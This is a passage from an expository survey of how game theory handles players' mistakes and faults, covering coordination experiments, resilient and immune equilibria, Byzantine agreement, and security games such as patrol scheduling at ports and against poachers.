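However, people don't always follow the short path. In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens had subjects on networks play repeated coordination games in which the better equilibrium was not risk dominant. Experienced subjects still coordinated on the better one. For inexperienced groups, the network's structure did not affect the chance of reaching it. Subjects' reactions to deviations also gave Frey and colleagues reason to doubt that noise favors risk dominance.

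### Do people err less when errors cost more?

Two experiments published in 2016 tried to settle the factual part of the dispute over error rates by recording individual mistakes. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 students in Hong Kong play in populations of 20 for 200 rounds. Everyone chose between two actions, a and b, and earned more when more of the others chose the same one. Each population had two groups, one of which did better if everyone chose a and the other if everyone chose b.

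More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, as the 1993 models assume. But mistakes were common enough that the population moved between the regions that lead to different equilibria at least five times in every session, and 27 times in one.

The mistakes looked little like independent accidents. In the first of the three games, when a was the best response, players who preferred a deviated 2.25% of the time and players who preferred b 20.85%. Players deviated 53% of the time if they had just deviated and 3% of the time if they had just chosen the best response. Some subjects said in exit surveys that they had deviated to signal unhappiness with the current outcome. Someone who keeps deviating until others join in can overturn an equilibrium much sooner than the counts for independent mistakes suggest.

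Lim and Neary found that mistakes became rarer as the payoff from the best response rose, but did not depend on the payoff from the mistake. A logit player should respond to both payoffs, because the probability of a mistake depends on the difference between them. None of the 12 sessions showed both effects with the sign that logit requires. The effect of the best-response payoff is less secure than it appears in the summary, because it was statistically clear in the third game and the pooled data but not in the first two games.

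If it holds, people make fewer mistakes when they are doing well, which is close to Bergin and Lipman's example. Yet the model with equal error rates predicted the outcomes best. In that model, the stochastically stable outcome is everyone choosing b in the first game and everyone choosing a in the other two, and Lim and Neary say the populations eventually converged to those outcomes. Logit errors favor b in the third game, and a model in which people deviate only towards their preferred action favors b in all three. The model with equal error rates was right in all three games even though its account of individual mistakes is wrong, but two hundred rounds are a weak test of a theory about the infinite long run, and starting points may have helped.

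Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found instead that people deviated from the best response less often when deviating would lose them more. In their experiment on networks, 96% of decisions were best responses. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) compares the two studies and notes that in both, people made fewer mistakes when the best response was also the option they preferred.

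Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. Lim and Neary note that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six different payoff levels, whereas theirs had 80. More levels make it easier to relate the size of a loss to the frequency of a mistake. Mäs and Nax's subjects also didn't know the shape of the network or the others' payoffs, so they had less information to use if they wanted to send a signal. People do seem to avoid some mistakes that would lose them a lot, but the payoff lost from a single choice doesn't explain deviations that people intend as messages.

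Some noise may come from misjudging payoffs. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* models small computational errors in valuing an option, and estimates from experimental data that they account for about half of the noise in strategic behavior. In that experiment, how often players coordinated depended systematically on the information they had in common.

Mäs and Nax also found that some people deviate more than others, whereas most models give everyone the same error rate. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) studies populations in which error rates differ, and extends the analysis to weakest-link games with any number of players. A lasting mixture of actions requires implausibly high error rates when everyone's rate is the same, but only moderate ones when rates differ. Part of the population can then keep choosing one action while the rest choose the other.

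## The bargaining table: protection against players who may do anything

Every theory so far relies on assumptions about which mistakes are likely. Computer scientists often can't make such assumptions, because a network has to keep working when some of its machines break down or are taken over by attackers. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, uses a simple game to show what Nash equilibrium leaves out. A group of n agents sits at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0.

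With two agents, this is the stag hunt, where staying corresponds to hunting the stag. An agent who leaves alone gets 1 instead of 2, so the equilibrium in which everyone stays is strict, and therefore perfect and proper. Groups can't gain by leaving either, because everyone who leaves gets 1 no matter how many go. But if even one agent leaves, the payoff of everyone still at the table falls from 2 to 0.

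As in the weakest-link game, the equilibrium can break down if mistakes persist, and larger groups tolerate fewer of them. If each of the other agents leaves independently with probability q, staying earns 2(1 − q)^(n−1) on average, which beats leaving only if

(1 − q)^(n−1) > ½.

With 10 agents, q must be below about 7.4%. With 100, it must be below 0.7%.

### Resilience and immunity

In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues defined two kinds of protection. Let σ be a strategy profile and uᵢ player i's expected payoff. For a group C, σ_C denotes its members' strategies and σ_−C denotes everyone else's.

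The profile σ is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. For every such coalition C, every alternative τ_C and every member i of C,

uᵢ(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. In another of Halpern's examples, players choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if everyone chooses 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In all other cases everyone gets 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't 2-resilient, because any two players can double their payoffs by both switching to 1.

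Robert Aumann studied coalitions in 1959, but ruled out only deviations that benefit every member. Abraham and colleagues also ruled out deviations that benefit even one member, because one player may control the others by hijacking their computers, threatening them or paying them.

The profile σ is t-immune if up to t players can do anything at all without hurting the rest. For every group T of up to t players, every alternative τ_T and every player i outside T,

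uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Resilience protects the plan against deviators who want to gain, while immunity protects the people who follow the plan. At the bargaining table, staying is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune.

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, no matter what up to t other players do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. The 2006 definition contained only the condition on coalitions. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, added immunity explicitly and let the members of a coalition talk privately. Private talk can change what a coalition does. Suppose a player can guess a partner's secret number, which is 0 or 1, or pass. A correct guess earns 5, a wrong guess loses 5 and passing earns 1. Without communication, guessing earns 0 on average, so the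 player passes. If the partner shares in the winnings and can reveal the number, the partner will reveal it and the player will guess correctly.

The t players may be rational but have aims that the designer of the game didn't foresee. Sharing files on the Gnutella network brought users no direct benefit and some risk of a lawsuit, so a selfish user would share nothing. Nearly 70% of users shared nothing, but the most active 1% of sharing hosts supplied almost half of all responses, perhaps because their owners enjoyed providing music to others.

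### When the best choice still leaves a player worse off

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002), Kfir Eliaz applied the idea of faulty players, from computer science, to the design of institutions. Eliaz calls a profile of actions a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each player's action remains a best response whatever up to k faulty players do, as long as all the others follow the profile. This is Nash equilibrium when k is 0, and when k is n − 1, where n is the number of players, each player's action must be at least as good as any alternative whatever everybody else does.

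This is weaker than immunity in one respect, since it requires only that players have no reason to change their choices. *Does Nash Envy Immunity?* (Yu, 2018) gives a game that shows the difference.

| | Movie | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Movie** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Shopping** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going to the movie earns a player one point more than shopping, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium in which both go to the movie is fault tolerant. But it isn't immune, because a player who goes to the movie gets 1 point instead of 4 if the other goes shopping.

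The same gap matters to a planner who wants a particular result. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best response. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. If all bid their true values, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If the third bids 20 by mistake, the third wins, pays 10 and loses 6, and the first gets nothing. The first bidder has no reason to regret bidding honestly, since winning would have meant paying 20, but the painting has gone to the person who values it least.

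Eliaz's fault-tolerant implementation therefore also requires the result to remain acceptable after any k players depart from the equilibrium. Eliaz proves that a planner can achieve this for a wide class of goals if there are n ≥ 3 players and k is below n/2 − 1. The proof assumes that the players know one another's preferences but the planner doesn't. In its mechanism, each player reports everyone's preferences and proposes an outcome.

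With seven players, up to two of whom may be faulty, the planner accepts an outcome that five players agree on, so two faulty players can't block it. If only four agree, the other three, at least one of whom must be sound, can overturn the outcome by uniting behind an alternative. The planner grants their request only if, according to the majority's report, none of the three prefers the alternative. The dissenters therefore gain nothing by objecting if the majority told the truth, but if it lied, one of them may prefer the alternative and have a reason to expose the lie.

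### Why robust equilibria are rare

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium (the case k = 1, t = 0), but Halpern notes that a (k, t)-robust equilibrium isn't guaranteed to exist for any other combination of k and t. The movie game has none with t = 1, because its only Nash equilibrium isn't immune.

Immunity is easy to achieve on its own. Yu proves that every two-player game has an immune profile. If each player wanted only to minimize the other's payoff, the resulting game would have a Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium neither player could lower the other's payoff any further, which is the definition of immunity. In the movie game, the profile in which both players go shopping is immune because both get 0, the lowest payoff in the game.

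It is hard for a plan to be immune and also give each player a reason to follow it. In an immune Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can lower the other's payoff or raise their own by deviating. Each player therefore gets exactly what they could guarantee against an opponent who wanted to hurt them. Any equilibrium that gives a player more than this relies on the other player's cooperation. In the movie game, a player can guarantee only 1, so an equilibrium that gives them 4 can't be immune.

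A similar limit applies to the bargaining table. Any agent can leave, and then nobody gets more than 1, so no 1-immune profile can give any agent more than 1 on average. Everyone leaving is a second strict equilibrium, in which each agent gets 1 whatever the others do, and it is (k, t)-robust as long as k + t is less than n. With immunity, each agent therefore gets at most half of what they would get if everyone could be relied on to stay.

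| Equilibrium, with one faulty player | No smaller coalition gains | Plan still optimal | Others unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, all stay | Yes | No | No |
| Ten agents, all leave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both go to the movie | Yes | Yes | No |

A "smaller coalition" here means any coalition short of the whole group. If all ten agents who had planned to leave agreed to stay, each would gain a point.

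### A mediator and the Byzantine generals

A trusted mediator, who collects private messages and sends advice, can create robust equilibria when the problem is that players don't know what others know or have been told. A mediator can't help in bargaining, because it can't stop players from leaving.

The standard example is Byzantine agreement, a problem that Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport introduced in 1980. An army has n soldiers, of whom up to t may be traitors. One soldier is the general, who prefers either to attack or to retreat. All loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must be the one the general prefers. This is simple with a mediator, because the general can state a preference to the mediator, who then tells everyone the same thing.

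Without one, three people can't solve the problem if one may be a traitor. Suppose the general tells soldier A to attack, but soldier B reports an order to retreat. B may be lying, in which case A must attack, because the general is loyal. Now suppose the general is the traitor and told B to retreat. A has heard the same messages as before, so A attacks. B has heard "retreat" from the general and "attack" from A, so B retreats for the same reason, and the two loyal soldiers do different things.

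More rounds of messages don't help, and the same argument applies to larger armies if a bloc of soldiers replaces each of the three people. So no protocol works if a third or more of the soldiers may be traitors and the soldiers can't sign their messages. With signatures that nobody can forge, B couldn't invent an order, and A could check what the general had written.

### How many players can replace a mediator

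Economists call conversation before a game cheap talk if it doesn't directly affect payoffs. Abraham and colleagues asked when players can replace a mediator with cheap talk and keep a (k, t)-robust equilibrium. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern later showed that the following bounds are the best possible in general.

| Players needed | What else the players need | Smallest n, k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest n, k = 1, t = 1 |
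|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Private channels | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone at once | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's public keys | 2 | 3 |

The last three rows allow a small error, so a player might gain a tiny amount by deviating. When n is at or below a bound, those tools aren't enough in at least one game, although they may be enough in others. The results also assume that messages arrive on schedule.

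The bound in the top row comes from secret sharing, which Adi Shamir devised in 1979. To hide a number, choose a random polynomial of degree m − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and give each player i its value at i. The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers. Any m shares determine the polynomial, but m − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret. Players can carry out the mediator's calculations on shares of everyone's private information and reveal only the result.

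Two things have to hold. The k + t possible deviators must not be able to work out the secret by pooling their shares, so m must be greater than k + t. And the others must be able to recover the polynomial even if k + t of the shares they receive are false. Two polynomials that each fit all but k + t of the n shares agree at n − 2(k + t) points or more. If that number is at least m, they must be the same polynomial, so there is no ambiguity. Hence

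k + t < m ≤ n − 2(k + t),

and some whole number m satisfies this only if n is greater than 3(k + t).

With four players and one possible liar, m = 2 works, and the polynomial is a straight line. At least three of the four points lie on the true line, and no other line passes through three of the points. With three players, any two points determine a line, so nobody can tell which point is false. But the players can tell that somebody lied, because the three points don't lie on one line. If they can then punish the liar, detection is enough to deter lying. The threat deters only the k players whose payoffs are known, not the t who may do anything, so the requirement on n falls to 2k + 3t.

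Deterring lies requires care, because a player could collect everyone else's shares and then keep quiet. Suppose each player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if only that player does, and 0 if nobody does. In the protocol that Abraham and colleagues describe, the players exchange shares over several rounds. In each round, the shares encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise encode a blank, and nobody knows which until everyone has revealed their shares. A player who holds back gets 2 with probability α. Otherwise the others notice the cheating and stop, and the player gets 0. An honest player gets 1, so holding back is no better on average if α is at most one half. If α is one half, the players learn the secret after two rounds on average.

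Setting α requires knowing the payoffs. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern also proved that the number of rounds can't have a fixed limit when n is more than 2k + 3t but at most 3k + 3t. Near a known last round, the threat to stop no longer deters players, much as the chain store has nobody left to deter in the last town. They concluded that an earlier protocol by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath, which always finished within a fixed number of rounds, could not be correct.

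### Large games

A single player usually matters less when there are many others. *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) illustrates this with people deciding whether to stay home during a pandemic. Staying home is worth h, and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of the others who go out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 1 − h.

Let h be 0.4, so that people go out 60% of the time. In a population of 1,001, suppose ten faulty people always go out. Together they raise the expected share of people out by 0.004, which lowers the value of going out for everyone else from 0.4 to 0.396. No one else loses more than 0.004 or could gain more than that by changing plans. The equilibrium is very close to immune and fault tolerant, though not exactly either, and it gets closer as the population grows.

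This protection exists because one person can change another's payoff by at most 1/(n − 1). At the bargaining table, one person can change everyone's payoff by 2 whatever the size of the group, so adding agents only makes a departure more likely. Yu reports that Ronen Gradwohl and Omer Reingold proved that every Nash equilibrium is approximately immune in certain games. Their *Fault tolerance in large games* covers anonymous games, in which only the number of people taking each action matters, and games whose payoffs respond gradually to other people's actions. Anonymity alone can't guarantee this immunity, because the bargaining table is anonymous too.

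Random choices can reduce the effect of one person's decision. If 10,000 people each go out with probability one half, the number who go out typically varies by about 50 up or down. One person's decision then changes the chance that the total passes any given threshold by less than one percentage point, even if a great deal depends on that threshold. At the bargaining table everyone stays for certain, so there is no random variation to hide a departure.

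Some equilibria protect players without any randomness. Suppose 101 people each choose A or B and get 1 for choosing what the majority chooses. If all plan to choose A, up to 49 of them can do anything without changing anyone else's payoff or best choice. But if the others are evenly split, one faulty player can decide which choice is best. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) gives a general condition for fault-tolerant equilibria to exist. Whatever the others plan, players must have a choice that stays best no matter what the faulty players do. The paper also shows that this condition often fails in games that have very tolerant equilibria, because faulty players matter most when the others' plans are far from those equilibria.

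Kalai's *Large Robust Games* proves that in large games with gradual payoffs, equilibria survive changes in who moves when, what players learn about each other and whether they can revise their choices. Faults can still do serious damage if people meet repeatedly and rely on rewards and punishments. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022) studies large populations in which some people may be committed to never contributing to a public good. Anyone can earn more than the population's average by copying these people, and because not everyone can beat the average, voluntary contributions collapse, even if the group can reward individual contributors. Contributions become possible again if the group can fine those who don't contribute.

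### Checking whether an equilibrium is robust

Checking a Nash equilibrium means considering each player's deviations separately, but checking deviations by coalitions of five among 100 players involves about 75 million groups, each with many joint deviations.

Yu proves that, in two-player games, finding an immune profile is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether a game has an immune Nash equilibrium is easier, and a fast algorithm can do it. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy has to guarantee that player's own payoff and hold the other's down, the same conditions that make two-player zero-sum games easy to solve.

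Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, studies infinitely long games in which players care about their average payoff per step. One example is a server that sends files to two clients. In one design, the server serves the client in its first slot before looking at the second. A client that reconnects as soon as its file arrives gets the first slot back every time, and the other client waits forever. Reconnecting benefits the first client, so the design is not resilient, and it harms the other, so the design is not immune. In three of the four designs Brenguier compares, a client can gain by reconnecting at the right moment.

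If strategies can use both chance and memory, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a game has a robust equilibrium. This is true even for ordinary Nash equilibrium (k = 1, t = 0) with three players, so robustness isn't the cause. If players don't randomize, an algorithm can decide the question with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

### Is protection against everything too much to ask?

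Wong, Levy and colleagues argue in *Regret-freedom isn't free* that (k, t)-robustness is unattainable in most real networks. Their theorem covers systems in which some participants must send messages to get any benefit and every message lowers its sender's payoff. If the recipient of the first message has crashed, the sender would have done better to stay silent. A robust strategy has to be a best response in that case too, so no robust equilibrium involves any communication. Abraham and colleagues' protocols avoid this problem because their players care only about the result and lose nothing by sending messages.

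Wong and colleagues compare the requirement to deciding whether to insure a car against theft. Insurance is a waste if nobody steals the car. A strategy without regrets would have to be the best choice whether or not the car is stolen, and even if an eccentric millionaire gives a fortune to people who go without insurance.

The theorem is less damaging than it first appears, because the only regret in its proof comes from wasted messages. If sending a message lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and a reply raises it by 10, a sender who thinks that 5% of recipients have crashed expects to gain 8.5. Allowing regrets of up to 1 would be enough to get around this proof. But Wong and colleagues also show that knowing who is faulty doesn't restore exact robustness, since sound players then refuse to deal with the faulty ones. Knowing how faulty players behave doesn't restore it either if they crash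 at the start.

They propose instead that players either maximize their worst-case payoff or assign probabilities to the possible faults and maximize their average payoff. Both approaches allow cooperation in an example where exact robustness doesn't. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, similarly builds players' awareness of possible faults into their payoffs before play begins.

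At a table of 100, an agent who stays earns 1.22 on average if each of the others leaves with probability 0.5%, and 0.74 if that probability is 1%. Leaving earns 1 in both cases, so the better choice depends on which rate is right, and few people could say. Eliaz adds that players may hold different beliefs about who is faulty and what the faulty players will do, and that a planner can't know all these beliefs. A fault-tolerant strategy is a best response to every one of them.

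Someone still has to choose t, but that takes much less information than estimating a player's average payoff, which also requires the probability of each thing the faulty players might do. If each of 100 players independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, more than five will be faulty in about one game in 1,900, whatever the faulty players do.

The independence assumption is the weak point when faults are deliberate. An accident at the bargaining table is as likely on an unimportant day as on an important one, but someone who wants to ruin the others will wait until it matters most that everyone stays, and may recruit more than t people to help.

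## Security patrols: planning against an attacker whose mistakes are uncertain

Protecting against every possible behaviour can mean giving up a lot, as it did in bargaining. Patrol planners usually know a little about how an attacker will behave. They can't say which target the attacker will choose, but they know that an unguarded valuable target is more tempting than a guarded worthless one. They have to decide how far to trust that knowledge.

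Game theorists call this problem a security game. A defender with too few guards to protect every target commits to a random schedule. An attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities and then picks one target. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before acting. Los Angeles International Airport used this kind of model to randomise its road checkpoints and dog patrols, and its planners assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

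### One guard and two rooms

Suppose a museum has one night guard and two rooms, one holding a painting and the other holding coins. The painting is hard to sell because it is famous. The coins are easy to sell, but the museum has insured them. A thief who enters the guarded room gets nothing, and the museum loses nothing.

| | Thief gains if unguarded | Museum loses if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Painting** | 4 | 10 |
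| **Coins** | 6 | 2 |

If the guard is with the painting with probability x, the thief expects 4(1 − x) from the painting and 6x from the coins, so the coins are the better target when x is above 0.4. In the Nash equilibrium without commitment, the guard is with the painting 40% of the time, the thief goes for the painting one time in six, and the museum loses 1.67 on average.

Commitment helps the museum. If a perfect thief knows that the guard is with the painting slightly more than 40% of the time, the thief always goes for the coins, and the museum loses only 0.8. The standard method sets the schedule at exactly 40% and assumes that an indifferent thief takes the coins, because a tiny increase would make the coins strictly better.

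A tiny shift in the guard's schedule is not enough against a logit thief. When the guard spends 40% of the time with the painting, the two rooms are equally attractive, so the thief tries the painting half the time and the museum loses 3.4. If the thief's precision λ is 1, raising the guard's time there to 41% only reduces the loss to 3.2. The best schedule against this thief keeps the guard with the painting 67% of the time. The thief then tries the painting about 6% of the time, and the museum loses 1.46. The best share of guard time is about 78% if λ is 0.5 and about 50% if λ is 5.

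### Modelling mistakes or insuring against them

The museum doesn't know λ, or whether the thief follows the logit formula at all. It can fit the formula to data and plan against the result, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) did in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Or it can do without a model of the thief's choices and limit the damage from the thief's mistakes.

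*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) describes two methods of the second kind. The earlier one, COBRA (2010), assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose payoff is within some margin of the best, and prepares for the most damaging of these choices. With a margin of 2.5 points, the museum should keep the guard with the painting just over 65% of the time, so that the attacker's payoff from the painting falls outside the margin.

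The newer method, MATCH, has no cutoff. When an attacker errs, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times what the error loses the attacker. With β at 1, the condition for the museum is

10(1 − x) − 2x ≤ 6x − 4(1 − x),

which holds when x is at least 0.64. This table gives the museum's average loss for each schedule:

| Guard's time with the painting | Perfect thief | Logit, λ = 1 | Logit, λ = 0.5 | Most damaging thief |
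|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (perfect thief assumed) | 0.80 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 6.00 |
| 64% (MATCH) | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 3.64 |
| 65% (COBRA) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 3.50 |
| 67% (logit, λ = 1) | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.74 | 3.30 |
| 83% (worst case) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The three middle schedules are nearly the same, although they come from different reasoning. The worst-case schedule makes the expected loss the same whichever room the thief chooses.

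Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, assumes that the opponent is rational with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does whatever hurts the defender most. Both sides choose at the same time, and a safe equilibrium always exists.

In the museum, the guard's schedule stays at 40% as long as ε is below one sixth, then jumps to 83%. Below that threshold, a rational thief compensates for the vandal by attacking the painting less often, so the guard still faces an attack on the painting one time in six. In Ganzfried's own example, which has three targets, the Nash schedule applies until ε reaches 0.314, a different schedule applies from there to 0.569, and the worst-case schedule applies above that. These jumps make the method awkward for a planner who can only guess ε. The method also makes the strong assumption that a rational attacker will compensate for an irrational one.

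### Contests in the laboratory

Yang and colleagues tested the methods with an online game modelled on the Los Angeles airport's eight terminals. Three of the game's eight gates were guarded, and players saw the chance of a guard at each gate and the reward or penalty for opening it. At least 80 people played each version, and each point was worth a cent.

Strategies planned against a logit attacker did significantly better than COBRA in five of seven sets of payoffs, with no clear difference in the other two. They did better than the strategy that assumes a perfect attacker in six of the seven. About 67% of players did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff, and 35% chose one outside the margin of error that COBRA allows. In one game, COBRA left a gate unguarded because an attacker could gain only one point there. About 14% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost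 6 points each time.

MATCH then did better than the logit strategy. Pita and colleagues tested 104 sets of payoffs with 363 people, who played 8,823 games. In the 100 new sets, MATCH won 42, lost 6 and drew 52, counting only statistically significant differences as wins. They had set β to 1 without tuning. The logit strategy used a λ of 0.75, and its predicted choices differed significantly from players' actual choices in 83 of the 100 sets.

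Re-estimating λ did not make the quantal response strategy beat MATCH. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each, which gave values from 0.01 to 1.39. In new games against 41 people, MATCH still won eight of the sets and lost none. Because MATCH had already won all 15, this result is weak evidence about typical games. But the logit formula did not accurately describe people's choices in any of the 15, so the problem was probably its assumption that people respond to expected payoffs.

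Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise and replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the features players see:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty).

The penalty is a negative number, so a harsher one makes a target less attractive. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points reduces the odds that a target is attacked by 63%, about the same as taking 2.7 points off its reward. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 people. The new model's predictions were statistically compatible with players' choices on 51% of 100 other sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for the ordinary logit model.

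They then ran experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. These are the significant results against MATCH, with 22 sets of payoffs in each row:

| Players and game | Feature model wins | Draws | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

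The experts had served in an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose a little more precisely than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 instead of 0.77, but were still far from perfect. The strategy that assumed perfect attackers did worse than the feature model in all 22 sets.

When Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the same weighted features and a tuned β, the feature model's lead shrank to five wins against three. Most of its advantage therefore came from better modeling of what attackers find attractive, which a planner can combine with either approach.

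### Patrol boats in Boston

The United States Coast Guard has used a logit model of the attacker to schedule patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), who describe the system in *PROTECT*, had no attacks from which to estimate λ. With the port's payoffs, the modeled attacker nearly always chose one target when λ was 4 and chose almost at random when it was 0.5. They settled on 1.5 because it gave the best average result if every value between 0.5 and 4 was equally likely.

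In simulations, this schedule did better throughout that range than one planned for a perfect attacker. It also did better when crews missed patrols. When the real chance of a patrol differed from the planned one by up to 0.1 or 0.2, it was the better schedule at every λ tested between 0 and 6. A schedule planned for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally bad for the defender to lose, so a missed patrol is likely to expose one of them.

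The evidence from the port itself is weaker. Before the change, patrols peaked on one day of the week and fell off on another, and valuable targets did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, valuable targets did get more visits, and the weekly pattern disappeared. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, with no documented reports before then. But the crews received new patrol guidance at the same time, and more reports could mean better patrols or more crime.

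None of these measures tests the logit model. Any random schedule that favoured valuable targets would have removed the weekly pattern. New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

### Poachers and the attacks nobody sees

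Poaching is common enough to provide data, and rangers in many parks record their patrols and the snares they find. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) project began by fitting a behavioural model to such records, and its researchers later turned to machine learning. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on two years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In a one-month trial of the paper's system, which was based on decision trees, rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set.

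Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call that trial inconclusive because it had no control group, so rangers might have found as much elsewhere. Xu and colleagues ran field tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, comparing areas that the model rated high, medium and low risk. They report that the tests confirmed the model's predictive power, and that rangers removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in a single month.

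According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), PAWS first predicts where poachers will strike, but it still uses a game-theoretic model to allocate patrols. Training the predictor to account for the game also improved the defender's results.

A snare in the patrol records proves that a poacher came, but an empty record may only mean that rangers didn't look hard enough, and they have never visited some areas. No choice of model removes this problem, but Xu and colleagues reduce it by training several models, each of which ignores "nothing found" records from patrols below a certain length and keeps every record of a snare.

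Without a correction, undetected attacks also distort estimates of how attackers respond to patrols. Suppose poachers follow the feature model above, with a weight of −9.85 on the chance of a patrol. Rangers patrol two otherwise identical areas, one 10% of the time and the other 50%, and detect attacks in proportion to their patrols. Each attack in the second area is five times as likely to be recorded, so an analyst who treated the records as complete would estimate the weight at about −5.8, making poachers seem much less afraid of patrols than they are.

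Field data can still show whether a model ranks places correctly, if rangers search high-risk and low-risk areas equally hard. They are much less informative about whether patrols reduce poaching. If rangers find fewer snares, poachers may have given up, moved somewhere rangers don't go, or hidden their snares better.

### How wrong the model can be

In the museum, the schedule planned for λ = 1 loses less than the worst-case schedule as long as the true λ is above about 0.6. Below that, the thief tries the painting too often. Underestimating λ does less harm. A schedule of 41%, planned for an almost perfect thief, does better than the λ = 1 schedule only if the true λ is above about 22.

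Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, asked the same question about computer networks in which a defender places decoys to trap intruders. They simulated attackers with a λ of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50, and tested plans that assumed each of these values against each attacker. In all 144 combinations, across four games, the logit plan did better than the plan for a perfect attacker, even when the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100.

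The margins were small in the game they studied most, between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a total loss of about 77. They also report gains of 46% to 175% from 25 other payoff settings, but the payoffs in those games were rescaled separately, so the margins in points are easier to interpret.

The advantage came from ties, as in the museum. The plan for a perfect attacker made five machines equally attractive and relied on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender. The same optimistic assumption did far more harm in another of the four games, where the defender expected to lose 63 points and lost about 80.

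Rahman and colleagues then kept the logit plan for λ = 2 and changed how the attacker chose targets. The plan won against 12 of 18 attackers, including some with noise of a different shape and some who settled for any good-enough target. It roughly tied with two and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points to four, who either always chose the best target apart from occasional random picks or reasoned at level 1. Rahman and colleagues did not test human attackers or MATCH, so the evidence on whether it is better to model mistakes or guard against them still comes from the experiments of 2012 and 2013.
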